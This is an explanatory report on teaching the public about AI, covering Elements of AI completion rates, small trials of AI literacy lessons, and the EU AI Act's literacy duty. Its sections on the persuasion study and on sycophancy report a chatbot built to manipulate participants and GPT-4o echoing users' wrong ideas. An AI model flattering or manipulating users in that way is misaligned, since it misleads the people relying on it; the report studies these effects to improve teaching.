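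The course has six chapters, which cover what AI is, how programs solve problems by searching through possible steps, real applications, machine learning, neural networks and the effects on society. It uses text instead of video so that people can reread it at their own pace, and its designers avoided pictures of brains on circuit boards (Heintz and Roos, 2021, *Elements of AI*). Learners answer 25 questions. Software marks the multiple-choice answers, while other learners grade the written ones before a teacher decides whether each passes. To earn a certificate, a learner must complete 90% of the exercises and get at least half of those right (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *Open online course Elements of AI*).

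### Enrolling, finishing and learning

More than two million people have signed up for the course. About 40% are women, which is more than double the average for computer science courses, according to the website.

Heintz and Roos report that more than 680,000 people started the course in its first three years and more than 80,000 completed it. The completion rate was 11.9% worldwide and 19.4% for the Swedish version. *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong* reports 11,498 certificates for 37,288 Czech enrolments, or 31%. These rates are high for a free online course. The average on edX, a large American platform, was 3.1% in 2017–2018.

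It is less clear whether 1% of Finns finished the course. In *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*, an announcement from the Finnish research centre FCAI, the university's rector says that about 2% of Finns had completed it, which would be about 110,000 people. But the same announcement gives 244,902 enrolments across the EU and a completion rate of 15.9%, which works out to about 39,000 people. Heintz and Roos counted little more than 80,000 people worldwide who had finished at about that time. The 2% probably refers to people who enrolled.

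Finishing is also weak evidence of learning, because the course did not test people before they started. Linköping University in Sweden, which gives credits for the course, checks students more strictly. They log in under their own names, answer six new questions, one for each chapter, and need at least four points to pass. Between autumn 2019 and the end of 2020, 2,606 of the 5,420 registered students passed. Students rated the university course 4.4 out of 5 in 2020. Heintz and Roos did not measure whether anyone used AI differently afterwards, though few people had access to a chatbot in 2021.

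A smaller public course in Cyprus came closer to measuring a change. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues describe it in *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*. The course ran from April to June 2025 and had eight units of videos, quizzes and live sessions. Of the 343 people who registered, 169 finished. Their average rating of their own AI literacy rose from 3.78 to 4.06 out of 5, and their positive attitudes rose from 3.79 to 3.87. Their negative attitudes and their ratings of their own ethical use of AI did not clearly change.

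The participants had chosen to take the course, 78% of them had a master's degree or a doctorate, and there was no comparison group. They also rated themselves, so the rise in their ratings may partly reflect confidence. Several asked for more practical training, including one who wanted to learn how to use ChatGPT properly.

### What happens when people use AI after a lesson

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teaching changes how people use AI. The study compared 76 French pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. Most were aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why they fail, and pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result and improving the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science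 problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

Puppart and Aru (2025) tried a much shorter lesson in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. Students spent an average of about four minutes on the longer text. Both groups then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

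| Trial | What the researchers measured | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Clerc and colleagues | Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| | Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| | Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| Puppart and Aru | Accepted a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| | Rejected a right answer | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The French workshop changed what pupils did, and their scores were slightly better. The workshop also seems to have made them better at rewriting prompts. In the comparison group, pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own tended to get worse results, but workshop pupils did not. But the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

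The Estonian text may have done more harm than good. Students who read the longer text accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, which could easily be due to chance, but they also rejected more right ones, which probably was not. Overall, they made the right decision 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the other students. Yet they felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

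Being suspicious also did little to help students who could not solve the puzzles themselves. Of the 69 times students in the two groups rejected a wrong answer, they then picked the right one only 22 times. Guessing among four options would have produced about 17 right answers.

The Estonian result is tentative because the study had only 36 students. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. But another experiment also found a drawback to encouraging distrust. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes how Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI that became less reliable. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

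A lesson that explains when to be careful can make people warier of asking AI risky questions without putting them off safer ones. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* reports a randomised trial that recruited 619 Australian adults without a university education. Some saw a short animation or a set of pictures about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, their intention to ask it riskier questions, which usually need a clinician's interpretation, averaged 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the pictures, compared with 3.12 in the control group. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change. These are stated intentions, which people do not always act on.

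### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* raised people's AI literacy scores and also tested whether they became harder to persuade. American adults played the part of a language model in a game lasting about 15 minutes. They chose the next token, imitated example answers and picked the response that people would prefer, and the game showed a penalty or reward after each choice. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no good reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

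*Train Yourself as an LLM* reports that the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among people who had played the game. If half of the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero. Participants also knew that they would not lose real money.

The researchers could not explain the effect by a change in knowledge or trust. People rated their own literacy, and those who gave themselves higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The game also included examples of manipulation, so players may have learned to recognise sales tactics without learning how a language model works. They resisted the charity and the hotel as well as the scam, so some of what they learned may have been a general reluctance to be persuaded.

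Other lessons have changed how people talk with a chatbot without improving their decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 adults with little experience of chatbots to rank items for surviving an emergency, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and then revise it. Everyone watched a general video about AI that mentioned chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Half then got general advice on prompts, while the others learned to leave their own assumptions out of a prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence.

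When users had received the special training, GPT-4o was less likely to put their wrong items in exactly the same positions. But it repeated the wrong items about as often as before, and these users' final rankings were no more accurate than those of people who got only the general advice. A user who asks for criticism still has to mention a bad idea before the chatbot can criticise it, and the chatbot may then keep it in the list. Both groups watched the general video, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without any teaching.

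Self-ratings would have hidden much of this. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI barely correlated with their scores (0.01). *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) found that people who used an interactive simulation of language models rated their AI literacy higher afterwards (3.77, up from 3.56), but so did people who read static material. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with higher AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. The study involved no teaching, but it gives course designers a reason to measure mistakes as well as confidence.

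### Missing facts and public attitudes

Roshni Modhvadia's objection to quizzing the public about AI is part of a wider criticism of the *deficit model*, the idea that people distrust a technology because they lack facts about it. Science communication researchers have largely abandoned this model as a general explanation, because people's attitudes also depend on what they value, whom they trust and who stands to gain or lose. Two people can agree on how a hiring program works and disagree about whether an employer should use it. Experts who follow the model also treat the public as an audience, and may learn nothing from people's objections.

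Part of this criticism applies to Elements of AI, which was designed to make people feel less threatened by AI, on the assumption that the feeling comes from misunderstanding. But a translator who completes all six chapters may correctly conclude that AI threatens her income. Learning can also make people more critical, as it did in Cyprus, where agreement that organisations use AI unethically rose from 3.66 to 3.81 out of 5.

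Despite this criticism, a course can succeed without changing how much people like AI, as long as it improves how they use it. The French workshop gives some evidence of this, since the pupils' attitudes barely changed but they became much more likely to question a poor answer. The Estonian text, though, apparently did not improve how people used AI. The link between low AI literacy and greater willingness to use AI is not a reason to judge a course by its effect on enthusiasm.

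### What European employers have to do

The European Union has made some teaching about AI a legal duty. Article 4 of its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies to *providers*, which develop AI systems, and *deployers*, which use them in their work. The original text, in the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required them to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, a German regulator's guide, quotes the Act's definition of AI literacy, which covers the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and an awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

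The duty began to apply on 2 February 2025. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI literacy deployer obligations 2026* explains that it covered low-risk systems as well as high-risk ones, and required no particular course or certificate. The level of literacy that counted as "sufficient" depended on what staff already knew, what they used the system for and whom it affected. A recruiter who uses software to rank applicants would need to know more about unfair results than a baker who uses a chatbot to write a menu.

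The article does not cover most people who use AI at home. A European law firm whose staff use ChatGPT has a duty to teach them about it, but the rule does not apply to a person who uses the same chatbot to prepare their own court case.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the AI literacy duty with encouragement, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The aim was to reduce administrative work, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament wanted to keep a duty, and in March 2026 it adopted its amendments by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The final law is a compromise that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus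 on AI enters into force today* (2026). It requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but drops the word "sufficient" from the duty.

*EU AI Act* (2026), by the German learning platform AI Campus, welcomes the decision to keep the duty and calls the change pragmatic. It notes that employers need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. AI Campus teaches AI, so it has an interest in employers having to train people, but the argument is reasonable because a small company could not easily tell when its staff knew enough and might have bought certificates just to be safe.

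The argument against the change is that a company can now support literacy without achieving much of it. If staff saw one set of slides and kept sending customers fabricated answers, a regulator could more easily have objected under the old wording that the training was not sufficient. The practical difference may be small, though, because the old phrase "to their best extent" did not guarantee literacy either.

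Neither version requires an employer to find out whether training reduces mistakes. The Elements of AI website now advertises a separate workplace course that promises "AI Literacy for your staff in 60 minutes". The trials give no reason to assume that an hour is enough, though it may be for some jobs. An employer could test the training by first giving staff 20 real tasks with a chatbot's answers, some of them wrong, and counting how many wrong answers they accept and how many right ones they reject. The employer could then repeat this with new tasks after the training and compare the results with those of staff still waiting for it, to see whether the hour had helped.

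### Keeping a course current

Elements of AI opened more than four years before ChatGPT and was available in 25 languages by 2021. Every important revision therefore has to be added to many translations. The Irish version directs learners to the global site for the most up-to-date course, but those who need a translation may have to wait for the new material.

Course designers can make updates easier by keeping explanations of training and prediction in the main text and putting claims about what current products can do on a separate, dated page that names each product. They would then have less to translate when a product changes. Linköping's experience suggests that frequent updates need not take much staff time. The university produced a new test roughly every month, and by 2021 a single master's student working one day a week handled most of the daily administration, with some help from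 an assistant and a lecturer.

The balance between trust and suspicion also needs updating as chatbots improve, because a lesson that makes people reject right answers does more harm when more of the answers are right. The same is true of adding a phrase of doubt to every answer. If the Estonian students reacted in the same way to a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time instead of 50%, those who had read the longer text would make the right decision about 62% of the time, and the others about 77%. The gap would grow from about 5 percentage points to 15, though this is a rough calculation from a small experiment.

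Exercises with a live chatbot stay useful longer than screenshots of its old mistakes. In the French workshop, pupils predicted how a chatbot would respond and then saw its actual response, and a teacher can repeat that exercise with each new model. If the chatbot now correctly answers a question it used to get wrong, the teacher can show the class both answers with their dates and ask pupils to find a question it still gets wrong.
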